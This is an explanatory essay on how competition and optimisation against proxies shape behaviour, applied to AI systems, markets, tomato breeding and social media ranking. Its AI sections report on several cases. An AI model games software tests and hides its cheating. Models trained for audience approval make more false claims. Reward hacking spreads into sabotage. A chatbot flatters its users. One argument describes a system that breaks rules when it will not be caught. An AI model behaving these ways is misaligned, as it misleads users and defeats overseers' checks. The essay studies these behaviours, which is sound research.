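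An owner loses $299 by running a filter, whatever the other owners do. All 1,000 owners might care about clean water and still pollute the lake. The problem therefore lies in how competition turns motives into behaviour, so kinder owners would not necessarily solve it.

Alexander gives several reasons why real societies have not lost everything they value. They often have more resources than they need to survive. Physical limits make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable, since starving workers produce little. In some contests, competitors win by satisfying people, such as customers or voters. People can also coordinate, for example by passing a law requiring every farm to use a filter. He worries that technology will weaken most of these protections. A sect that wants as many members as possible is limited by how fast women can bear children, but a population of digital minds could copy itself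 until each copy had barely enough resources to run.

The blog post *slaying alexanders moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when being only 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. Suppose this means that each owner values a dollar lost by someone else at 5 cents. A filter saves its buyer $1 and everyone else $999, so it is worth about $51 to her. She would buy a $40 filter, but she would buy a $300 one only if she valued other people's dollars at about 30 cents. A little altruism can therefore solve problems that have a cheap solution. But if the least profitable farms go out of business, altruists who pay for filters will be among the first to close.

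Alexander writes that no scientist has an incentive to adopt stricter statistical methods on her own. One of his readers replied that scientists can give more praise to colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average, and so raise the standard gradually without all switching at once. This is another example of partner choice, and it works if praise affects careers and scientists can see which methods their colleagues use.

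### Selection among AI systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applies this reasoning to AI in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and companies and armies that refuse to use them may lose to those that do. He expects the most widely copied systems to behave selfishly, by which he means spreading at the expense of humans, intentionally or not.

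One of his examples compares a system that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught, or may break the law when the fine is smaller than the profit. The second has more options. If breaking a rule earns $1 million and regulators catch one offender in ten, the second system comes out ahead on average with any fine below $10 million. With a larger fine, it earns more by obeying and does no better than the first. Fines can therefore make both systems behave the same way in cases that regulators can see, but they give the second system no reason to obey when it is certain that nobody will find out.

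Hendrycks also doubts that reciprocity will protect humans. Selfish people today depend on others to get things done, but AI systems may eventually have little need for people. The AI systems would then be like the humans in Hume's example, dealing with creatures that have nothing to offer them and cannot fight back.

The main weakness of the argument is that people choose which AI systems to copy. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in 2024 that this is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Dogs are much tamer than wolves because people bred from the tame ones, and a company could similarly discard systems that deceive their users. Muir's hens support this, but the violent commercial birds show that breeders may also select for other traits. Buyers might prefer a system that deceives regulators or competitors on their behalf, just as pig farmers preferred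 aggressive animals. Hendrycks also expects people to gradually hand over decisions, including which systems to build next, which would weaken the comparison with dogs over time.

### Relief from competition

In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander considers when less competition produces better results. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that can evolve an eye only in three steps, each adding one part. Each part makes an animal need 1% more food and is useless without the other two. If the fittest animals always win, those with one part die out and eyes never evolve. If luck or plentiful food lets some of them survive, a descendant may eventually have a complete eye and outcompete the rest. With no competition at all, though, the eye would not spread.

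Alexander's example from industry is Japanese carmaking. After the Second World War, Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars, which gave companies such as Toyota time to develop their own methods. Those methods proved better than American ones, and American tariffs were low enough that American carmakers had to adopt the Japanese methods or lose customers. Alexander says that his history may need correcting.

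No animal or company can give itself this kind of relief, because its rivals would overtake it. Alexander's solution is competition at two levels, where groups compete partly through the rules they impose on their members. A university can give its researchers permanent jobs so that they can spend years on a difficult problem without publishing much. If this leads to better research, the university gains prestige and others copy it. The body restrains its cells in a similar way. By contrast, the retailer Sears made its departments trade with one another like rival firms, and Alexander counts this among the main causes of the company's collapse.

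A reader objected that crossing the gap is not the hardest part. Evolution can change an animal in hundreds of thousands of ways at every step, and almost none of them lead towards an eye. Without selection, animals would never evolve one, however long they had. By this reasoning, Toyota needed both time and some way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

Art or kindness that never brings a competitive advantage needs permanent relief from competition, while the eye and the Toyota factory needed relief only until they became advantageous. Competition between groups could provide that relief if groups with art did better, but they would then keep only as much art as helped them win. Fair treatment within a company is limited in the same way, and rules that stop employees from cheating each other may make the company better at cheating its customers.

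### Patience instead of selfishness

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues in "Why might the future be good?" (2013) that natural selection need not favour selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both plan well, they will be equally successful. In his view, selection favours those who care most about the distant future, because they save and invest while others spend.

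Christiano gives two reasons why history looks different. Animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so they had to evolve an immediate desire for food or mates. People and organisations cannot reliably pass on their values, because children make up their own minds and new staff bring their own values. He expects machines that plan well and copy their goals accurately to remove both limits.

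In the earlier example, musicians who cared about the far future would therefore stop playing and reinvest everything. They would grow at 3% like their rivals and could return to music later. This makes Christiano's altruists the reverse of Kant's shopkeeper. They have moral motives, but while the competition lasts, they may behave like anyone else who wants resources. To act differently, they would need their claims to be secure enough that a rival who kept expanding could not take what they had, and if the competition never ends, they may never get that chance.

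*On Evolved Values* (2021) disputes the optimistic conclusion with the example of someone who spreads the colour purple. If purple does not help the things she promotes alongside it to reproduce, it will decline when they decline. A donor who gives away her fortune to spread generosity might be in the same position. This is a good objection when altruists spend early, but Christiano's argument is about altruists who wait to spend.

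People's patience is also weak evidence of what they want. A religious fanatic or a dynasty obsessed with its own glory might plan for a thousand years as carefully as a philanthropist. Christiano thinks that when people consider the long term, their preferences are close to the moral views they profess. He guesses that a future shaped by a mixture of these preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits he is judging mainly from academics and intellectuals. Researchers could ask a broader group how much they would sacrifice for the distant future, then compare what the most patient among them would do with that future.

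Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* supports a related hope that people might reach a very good future even if only a narrow range of futures would be very good, just as engineers found the few ways of shaping metal that produce an aeroplane. The essay adds that natural selection produced wings more than once. But engineers were trying to fly, and wings helped animals leave offspring. A very good future would likewise need either enough people aiming for it or some advantage for those who brought it about.

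### Goals that promote intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues, in reply to the *orthogonality thesis*, that competition favours some goals over others. The thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The essay accepts that such a machine is possible, but argues that long competition between self-improving systems is unlikely to produce one.

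The essay predicts that rivals that value intelligence and keeping their options open for their own sake will tend to beat a paperclip maximiser, mainly because they avoid the work of preserving a fixed goal. To conquer the world, a paperclip maximiser would have to learn an enormous amount of physics, economics and strategy. As its understanding changed, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and it would have to resist changes to itself that made it more effective but less devoted to paperclips.

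Christiano's argument suggests the reply that a patient paperclip maximiser would also pursue intelligence and keep its options open until it had won. According to the essay, an agent can behave this way without valuing the behaviour for its own sake, but its goal probably would not survive repeated self-improvement. Much therefore depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep the goal. The disadvantage could be tiny, since a definition of "paperclip" would take up very little of a superintelligence's memory. But the musicians lost nearly all their share through a difference of 0.3 percentage points a year, so even a small disadvantage could matter if the competition lasted long enough.

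The essay also uses humans as weak evidence. Natural selection gave people simple drives for food, sex and status, but intelligent people built particle accelerators and devoted themselves to chess. This shows that goals can broaden as minds become more capable, but not that competition rewards the broader goals. Chess players and monks do not usually leave more descendants than other people, and they may exist mainly because humans currently have resources to spare.

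A commenter questioned whether intelligence wins, arguing that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings, and that a world of programs that need few resources and copy quickly might favour vast numbers of simple ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change their surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That reply is reasonable if the contest is for control, but simple programs could do a great deal of damage without controlling anything. The essay treats powerful but unreflective systems as the main near-term danger.

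The essay also considers a system that wins before competition has had time to change its goals, and then stops any rival from arising. The author answers that holding on to power would require constant thought, since the winner would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. But a system could do all this thinking just to make paperclips. The author would find the argument much less comforting if a narrow goal became permanent in this way. The argument would also be weaker if models kept their original training goals as their understanding changed, or if systems with narrow goals regularly beat those that seek intelligence.

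Even if the argument is right, it does not predict moral behaviour or moral motives. A mind that valued intelligence above everything else might produce things worth having, such as knowledge or new forms of beauty, and the essay's author hopes it would. It might also have no use for people, and the author does not claim that peaceful coexistence with humans is likely.

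## Experiments that train AI systems on a measured target

Researchers can train a language model to raise a score and measure what happens to the quality the score is meant to represent, although they cannot observe AI systems competing for centuries.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Later work builds on a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. For 100,000 pairs of answers, they recorded which answer this reference model scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and used each as a proxy for the reference model.

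They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model wrote n answers to a prompt and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself on that score. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in the reference score, these curves fitted the results:

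best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how much the proxy's errors matter later. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the reference score peaked and then fell.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, round numbers chosen for illustration, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain doesn't disappear until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

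Larger proxies weakened the decline, and training them on more comparisons also led to better answers. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, although the researchers tried only two sizes. Adding a KL penalty, the safeguard that Kwa and colleagues analysed, had much the same effect on the reference score as stopping early.

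Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in value mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent, bell-shaped errors could not have caused it, because with such errors more selection would always bring more value.

The reference was itself a model, so the experiment shows one model's score falling as another's rises. People might have begun to dislike the answers before or after the reference score began to fall. The proxies and the reference had similar designs and may have shared some errors, which would hide part of the damage. Human judgement can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

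### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Some methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the reference. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

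But optimising for an imperfect proxy doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a proxy ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

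Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others. The most that an optimiser can gain is therefore about what it would get from the best of 2M draws:

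gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

This is the most favourable case, in which every answer is relevant to every prompt and the KL divergence is unrestricted. The limit is 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. Doubling the thousand-comparison limit to 7.8σ would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

The test of the rule used a reference model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak reference score grew about as slowly as the rule predicts. In the main test, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the logarithm itself explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted much worse.

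Real answers are not independent, because a comparison between two of them gives a reward model some information about similar ones. Even so, Aouad and colleagues found that with real answers, more data lets a developer optimise only a little harder before quality peaks.

Training against a more accurate judge does not always produce better results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that a judge model preferred. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, while others gave only a verdict. As a reference, they used a larger model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, which picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often about stories that people had written, but in seven of eight matched settings, training with a verdict-only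 judge led to a higher peak rating from the reference.

One story-writing model trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. If these ratings work like chess ratings, the reference would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. At the same point in training, a model trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge was rated 542.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a training target. This supports what Grace's critics said about the face detector. However, the comparison may have favoured the verdict-only judges, because the reference was also a verdict-only model trained by the same method. Raychev and colleagues made a limited check with a different reference model, but the results were inconclusive overall.

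Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used ratings from real people. They took existing texts, such as summaries and translations, and gave more weight to those with higher proxy scores. For small values of the KL divergence K, the gain in human ratings is approximately

A√K + BK.

A depends on how closely the proxy tracks human ratings, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B, so the correlation alone does not determine the curve. Choi and colleagues estimated both numbers from some of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with A alone.

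They tested K only up to 0.10. Choosing the better of two answers gives a K of about 0.19, by the best-of-n formula. Their results are good evidence that very weak optimisation can produce texts that people rate higher, but they did not test the range where the other experiments found a decline.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

A reward model is meant to measure quality, whereas a seller may care only whether the customer buys. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

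A language model played twenty people with different biographies, who compared two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the models on the version that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of both versions. Throughout, they instructed the models to be truthful, and they used another language model to look for false claims and other harm.

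These are the results for the second method, where an even contest would be 50%:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
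| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. One trained model made up the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. Another changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look more precise than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. Both pairs mix results from different training methods, and the election pair also mixes the two models. The sales and deception percentages are not comparable either, because the sales gain is 6.3 percentage points above an even split, while the 14.0% rise is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

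If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, as the number of false posts rose from about 17 to 49. But Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts also became more popular. Training for approval can therefore make a model less truthful, but greater popularity didn't always come with more false claims. The experiment also doesn't show whether the false claims won people over or were a side effect of a livelier style.

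El and Zou asked real people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. The participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), which is close to the result with simulated customers. But the customers judged only the descriptions, while a real buyer can return a case that turns out not to be silicone and avoid the seller next time.

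The experiment also had no rival companies, because each model learned from comparisons between its own messages. It tested what happens when approval is the criterion, but not whether one seller's dishonesty would force others to copy it.

### Cheating on tests

AI systems can also cheat when a computer program, rather than an audience, judges their work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, on software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model had the highest rate of cheating recorded for any publicly tested model. It exploited faults in the test setup, found solutions it was not meant to see and tried to conceal what it had done.

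METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
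| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting the cheating as success instead of failure changed the result by a factor of more than 20. If a developer trained a model on a score that missed the cheating, the training would reward it as much as honest work. But METR tested a finished model, so its results cannot show how much training contributed to the cheating.

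Optimisation can also game a score without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes optimising only a system's prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. One change raised a score for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking high-scoring wording, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

### When a higher score meant better work

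Optimising for a score can also improve the work itself. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) left a small language model unchanged and revised only its *harness*, the instructions that surround it. The model attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation. An optimiser used records of these attempts to propose new instructions and kept those that improved the results.

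Revising only the instructions about checking and correcting mistakes raised the success rate from 64.2% to 76.1% on 134 new tasks. The model succeeded at 22 tasks it had previously failed and failed at six it had previously completed. The new rules included not repeating an action that had no effect, opening closed containers before taking things from them, checking that an object was in hand before putting it down, and stopping once the task was complete. These rules help with the task itself and don't exploit a flaw in the scoring.

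The gain is less certain than the main result suggests. With twice as many trial runs, success rose only to 72.4%, a rise that could be due to chance. Dividing the trial runs between four parts of the instructions produced almost no gain, and none of the versions helped significantly on a simulated shopping site.

A program checked exactly whether the model had completed each household task, so a misleading answer would not have scored well. This check ruled out the undesirable way to succeed, as the researchers did with the burying beetles. The optimisation was also weak, since the best result took only 32 trial runs.

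The optimiser did not exploit the shopping score, although that score was easier to game. Nguyen and colleagues find this encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what the optimiser would do with more trials, because it found no instructions worth keeping in that case, honest or otherwise.

### Whether good work and good conduct go together

Good work and good conduct might go together in language models for a different reason than in Muir's hens, because the models learn about both from human writing. If careful programmers in that writing also tend to be honest and considerate, training a model to write better code might improve its conduct too.

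The main evidence for such a connection comes from training models to do bad work. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. It did not occur when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

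One possible explanation is that training on the code also raises the probability the model gives to the kind of author who would write it. Suppose the model starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the author is malicious, and a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to hide a security flaw. After three examples of hidden flaws, the odds are about eight to one that the author is malicious. That author would probably answer other questions maliciously too. But if a teacher asks for flawed code for a lesson, an honest programmer is as likely as a malicious one to write it, so the odds do not change.

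This is only an analogy for what happens inside a neural network. OpenAI researchers gave it some support in 2025 by reporting that internal features resembling a persona helped control emergent misalignment.

The result gives optimists a reason to expect good qualities to occur together in language models, which Yudkowsky does not consider in his argument about an indifferent optimiser. But the educational examples also contained insecure code and had no such effect, so the models seem to have connected other misconduct with deceit rather than with bad work.

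Training on secure code did not make the models behave worse, but there is no evidence here that it improved them. An optimist needs evidence that training on useful work improves behaviour on other tasks. Researchers could test this by taking models that behave badly, training some on good code and others on different harmless text, and comparing their answers to unrelated moral questions.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported that reward hacking similarly led to other misbehaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less in other tests.

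As with the educational code, the effects of similar behaviour depended on whether it went against what people had asked for. If models do learn honesty and competence together, training on a score that they can raise only through honest work may help to preserve their good conduct, but rewarding forbidden cheating may damage their conduct even on tasks that the score doesn't cover.

The connection can also depend on context. After ordinary safety training, Anthropic's model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, leaving a model that misbehaves only when the context contains certain cues. Such a model might pass most tests. Telling a model that cheating is permitted could have a similar weakness if the model learns to associate misconduct with particular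 instructions instead of avoiding it altogether.

### From the laboratory to released systems

Researchers can test how training on a criterion changes a model by comparing the model before and after training, or by training copies of it on different data. These experiments don't show how often released systems develop the same problems, because developers of those systems usually combine several kinds of training, look for bad behaviour and change the reward when they find it.

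Gao and colleagues estimated how much one such correction might help. If developers collect new human judgements and retrain the proxy so that training proceeds in k equal stages, their formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5, the gain rises from about 3.4 with one stage to 4.8 with four. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes α and β stay the same at every stage. New judgements help only with problems the judges can see. People who enjoy flattery, for example, may keep rewarding it.

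Companies also restrict some kinds of training. OpenAI rejected the job when El and Zou tried to use its public service to train one of its models on election messages. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

Simulated customers may become more realistic as people use AI assistants to shop. A seller's model would then have to persuade another model, as it did in the experiment. El and Zou suggest that training in simulation would resemble real conditions in such a market. How much sellers benefited from false claims would depend partly on whether buyers' assistants checked them.

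Released systems may also have abilities that the laboratory models lacked. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide its cheating suggest that some systems may already be close to being able to do this.

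## Markets and services in use

Companies adjust their products to what sells, and millions of people then live with the results.

### When profit serves buyers

The optimist's best argument about markets is the *first welfare theorem*. If a market meets certain conditions, it settles in a state where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions are that buyers and sellers know what they are trading, their trades do not affect third parties, nobody is large enough to influence prices, and people can trade everything they care about.

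To prove this, suppose some other way of making and sharing goods would leave Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new share must cost more than she can afford at market prices, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as their present one, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. All the new shares together would therefore cost more than the present ones. But firms that maximise profit already make the most valuable output they can at those prices, so they could not produce the new shares.

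In such a market, firms profit only by making what buyers choose, which is the kind of link Yudkowsky found missing from natural selection. But "better off" here means having what one would choose to buy, which may not be what one values on reflection. The outcome can also be very unequal. If one man owned everything and enjoyed all of it, any sharing would make him worse off, so that outcome would also be Pareto efficient.

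Real markets do not meet all the conditions. Alexander's fish farms, for example, pollute each other's water. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that meeting more of the conditions does not always help. A monopoly that pollutes a river usually sells less than competing firms would, so breaking it up could lower prices but make the river dirtier.

### The price of light

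Light is one of the clearest successes. The economist William Nordhaus measured the price of illumination itself, instead of the price of lamps or fuel. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood would once have produced 1,000 lumen-hours of light. A candle gives off 13 lumens, so this is about 77 hours of candlelight. By 1800, the same amount of light took about five hours of work. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, an article on an advocacy site, lists Nordhaus's figures for the efficiency of different lamps:

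| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Candle made from sperm whale wax | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

The 1992 bulb uses about 15 watt-hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, someone who earns $10 an hour can pay for that light with about half a second of work, not counting the price of the bulb.

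Official statistics missed most of this gain. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. An index that tracks the prices of lamps and fuel can easily miss how much more light each new kind gives.

Lamp makers competed for profit, and nobody set brightness as a target. But buyers could see how well a lamp lit the room and switch to a better one, so a maker would have found it hard to profit for long from a dim lamp. These conditions are close to what the theorem requires.

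But the market alone does not explain the fall in price. In a radio programme carried by WFDD, Nordhaus says that lighting improved only modestly from Babylonian times until about 1800, and then much faster. People had already been trading lamp oil for thousands of years by then. The programme cites the growing number of scientists in the 1800s and the invention of kerosene. The theorem is about making good use of known methods, so it cannot explain why new ones appeared. The price of light also left out costs to third parties, including the whales.

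### Tomatoes bred to travel

Tieman (2017) explains in *Bringing the flavor back to modern tomatoes* that tomato breeders have concentrated on yield, disease resistance, shelf life and fruit firm enough to ship. These traits make it possible to sell tomatoes all year, but the fruit gradually lost flavour when breeders did not also select for it.

Geneticists have traced part of the loss to one gene. Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes* reprints, with notes, a 2012 paper by Ann Powell and colleagues. For about 70 years, breeders had chosen plants whose unripe fruit was a uniform light green, because the fruit ripened evenly and growers could more easily judge when it was ready. Powell's team found that all the uniform varieties they examined had one extra letter of DNA in the gene *SlGLK2*. The extra letter cuts the gene's protein from 310 amino acids to 80, which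 disables it.

The working *SlGLK2* gene helps unripe fruit to build chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that use light to make sugar. A tomato can make up to a fifth of its sugar this way and gets the rest from the leaves. Ripe fruit with the working gene had 10% more dissolved solids, which are mostly sugars and acids. When the researchers gave a uniform variety a similar gene from another plant, glucose and fructose in the ripe fruit rose by 40% and yield did not fall. Osorio, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic and metabolic effects of ripening mutations and vine detachment*, note that growers also use other mutations that keep tomatoes firm for longer but affect their colour and nutritional value.

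In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute suffers because it competes for resources. The result suggests that an attribute can also suffer for another reason. Sweetness apparently did not have to compete with yield, but breeders lost some of it because they were selecting for the colour of unripe fruit, which the same gene affected. Powell and colleagues call the harm to quality unintended. The sweeter engineered fruit was dark green all over before it ripened, though, so growers might still have found it harder to judge when to pick.

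Powell and colleagues measured sugar, which is only part of flavour. Tieman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor*, measured flavour chemicals in 398 modern, traditional and wild varieties. About 75 tasters rated roughly 100 of the varieties, which let the researchers identify the chemicals that mattered most to people. Modern commercial varieties contained significantly less of many of these chemicals. Sanwen Huang, one of the researchers, told FoodNavigator in *Make tomatoes tasty again* (2017) that 13 were reduced.

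Selecting tomatoes for sugar would have been an imperfect remedy. *Sensory sacrifices when we mass-produce mass produce* describes an earlier tasting of 66 varieties, in which people rated Matina twice as sweet as Yellow Jelly Bean, although it had 10% less sugar. Matina seemed sweeter because it contained more of certain aroma chemicals. Tomatoes contain more than 400 aroma compounds, at least 20 of which affect flavour, so, according to Tieman, breeders found taste panels and chemical tests too slow and expensive to use routinely.

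Breeders chose which traits to select for, and they mainly served growers and shippers. Shoppers could see a tomato's colour but couldn't taste it before buying, so the market did not fully meet the theorem's condition about information. Shoppers also contributed to the loss of flavour by looking for evenly red fruit. They could avoid bland tomatoes by growing their own or paying more for traditional varieties, and some did. Others may have preferred a cheap, bland tomato in January to none at all. If so, the loss of flavour was partly a trade-off they accepted.

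The loss of flavour in tomatoes was reversible because people had kept the old varieties. Tieman and colleagues identified stretches of DNA linked to flavour, so a breeder can now test a seedling instead of waiting to taste its fruit. In *Team discovers key to restoring great tomato flavor* (2017), their colleague Harry Klee estimated that it might take three to four years to breed the traits into new varieties. The test makes it possible to select for flavour, but if shops pay growers by weight, growers still have little reason to choose a tastier variety that yields less.

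### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media companies can measure almost immediately how people respond to a post. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. The company's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when posts appeared in chronological order.

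In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

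These are some of the differences between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
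| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Engagement was therefore a slightly useful guide to what people wanted overall, but a misleading one for politics. If the ratings followed bell curves, a person would prefer a random tweet from the engagement feed to one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%, a harm that the overall average does not show.

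The comparison is better than most because it accounts for whom people chose to follow. However, the participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The researchers also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. But if writers learn to post what the ranking favours, the chronological feed will become angrier too, and comparing the two feeds will understate the harm.

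Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed. But most of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed. When the researchers instead broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

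People's stated wishes are closer to human values than their clicks are, but they are still a proxy. A partisan may sincerely want to read insults about the other party, yet agree on reflection that a country is worse off when everyone reads them.

Twitter chose the ranking criterion, and users could switch to the chronological feed, which gave them more control than tomato shoppers had. But they could not see which posts the ranking had left out. Switching did not correct the ranking or protect a user from neighbours who were still reading angry posts about people like her. Milli and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so engagement remains the main target for ranking.

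### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI had a more direct signal, because ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

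OpenAI says the update included a new reward signal based on these ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

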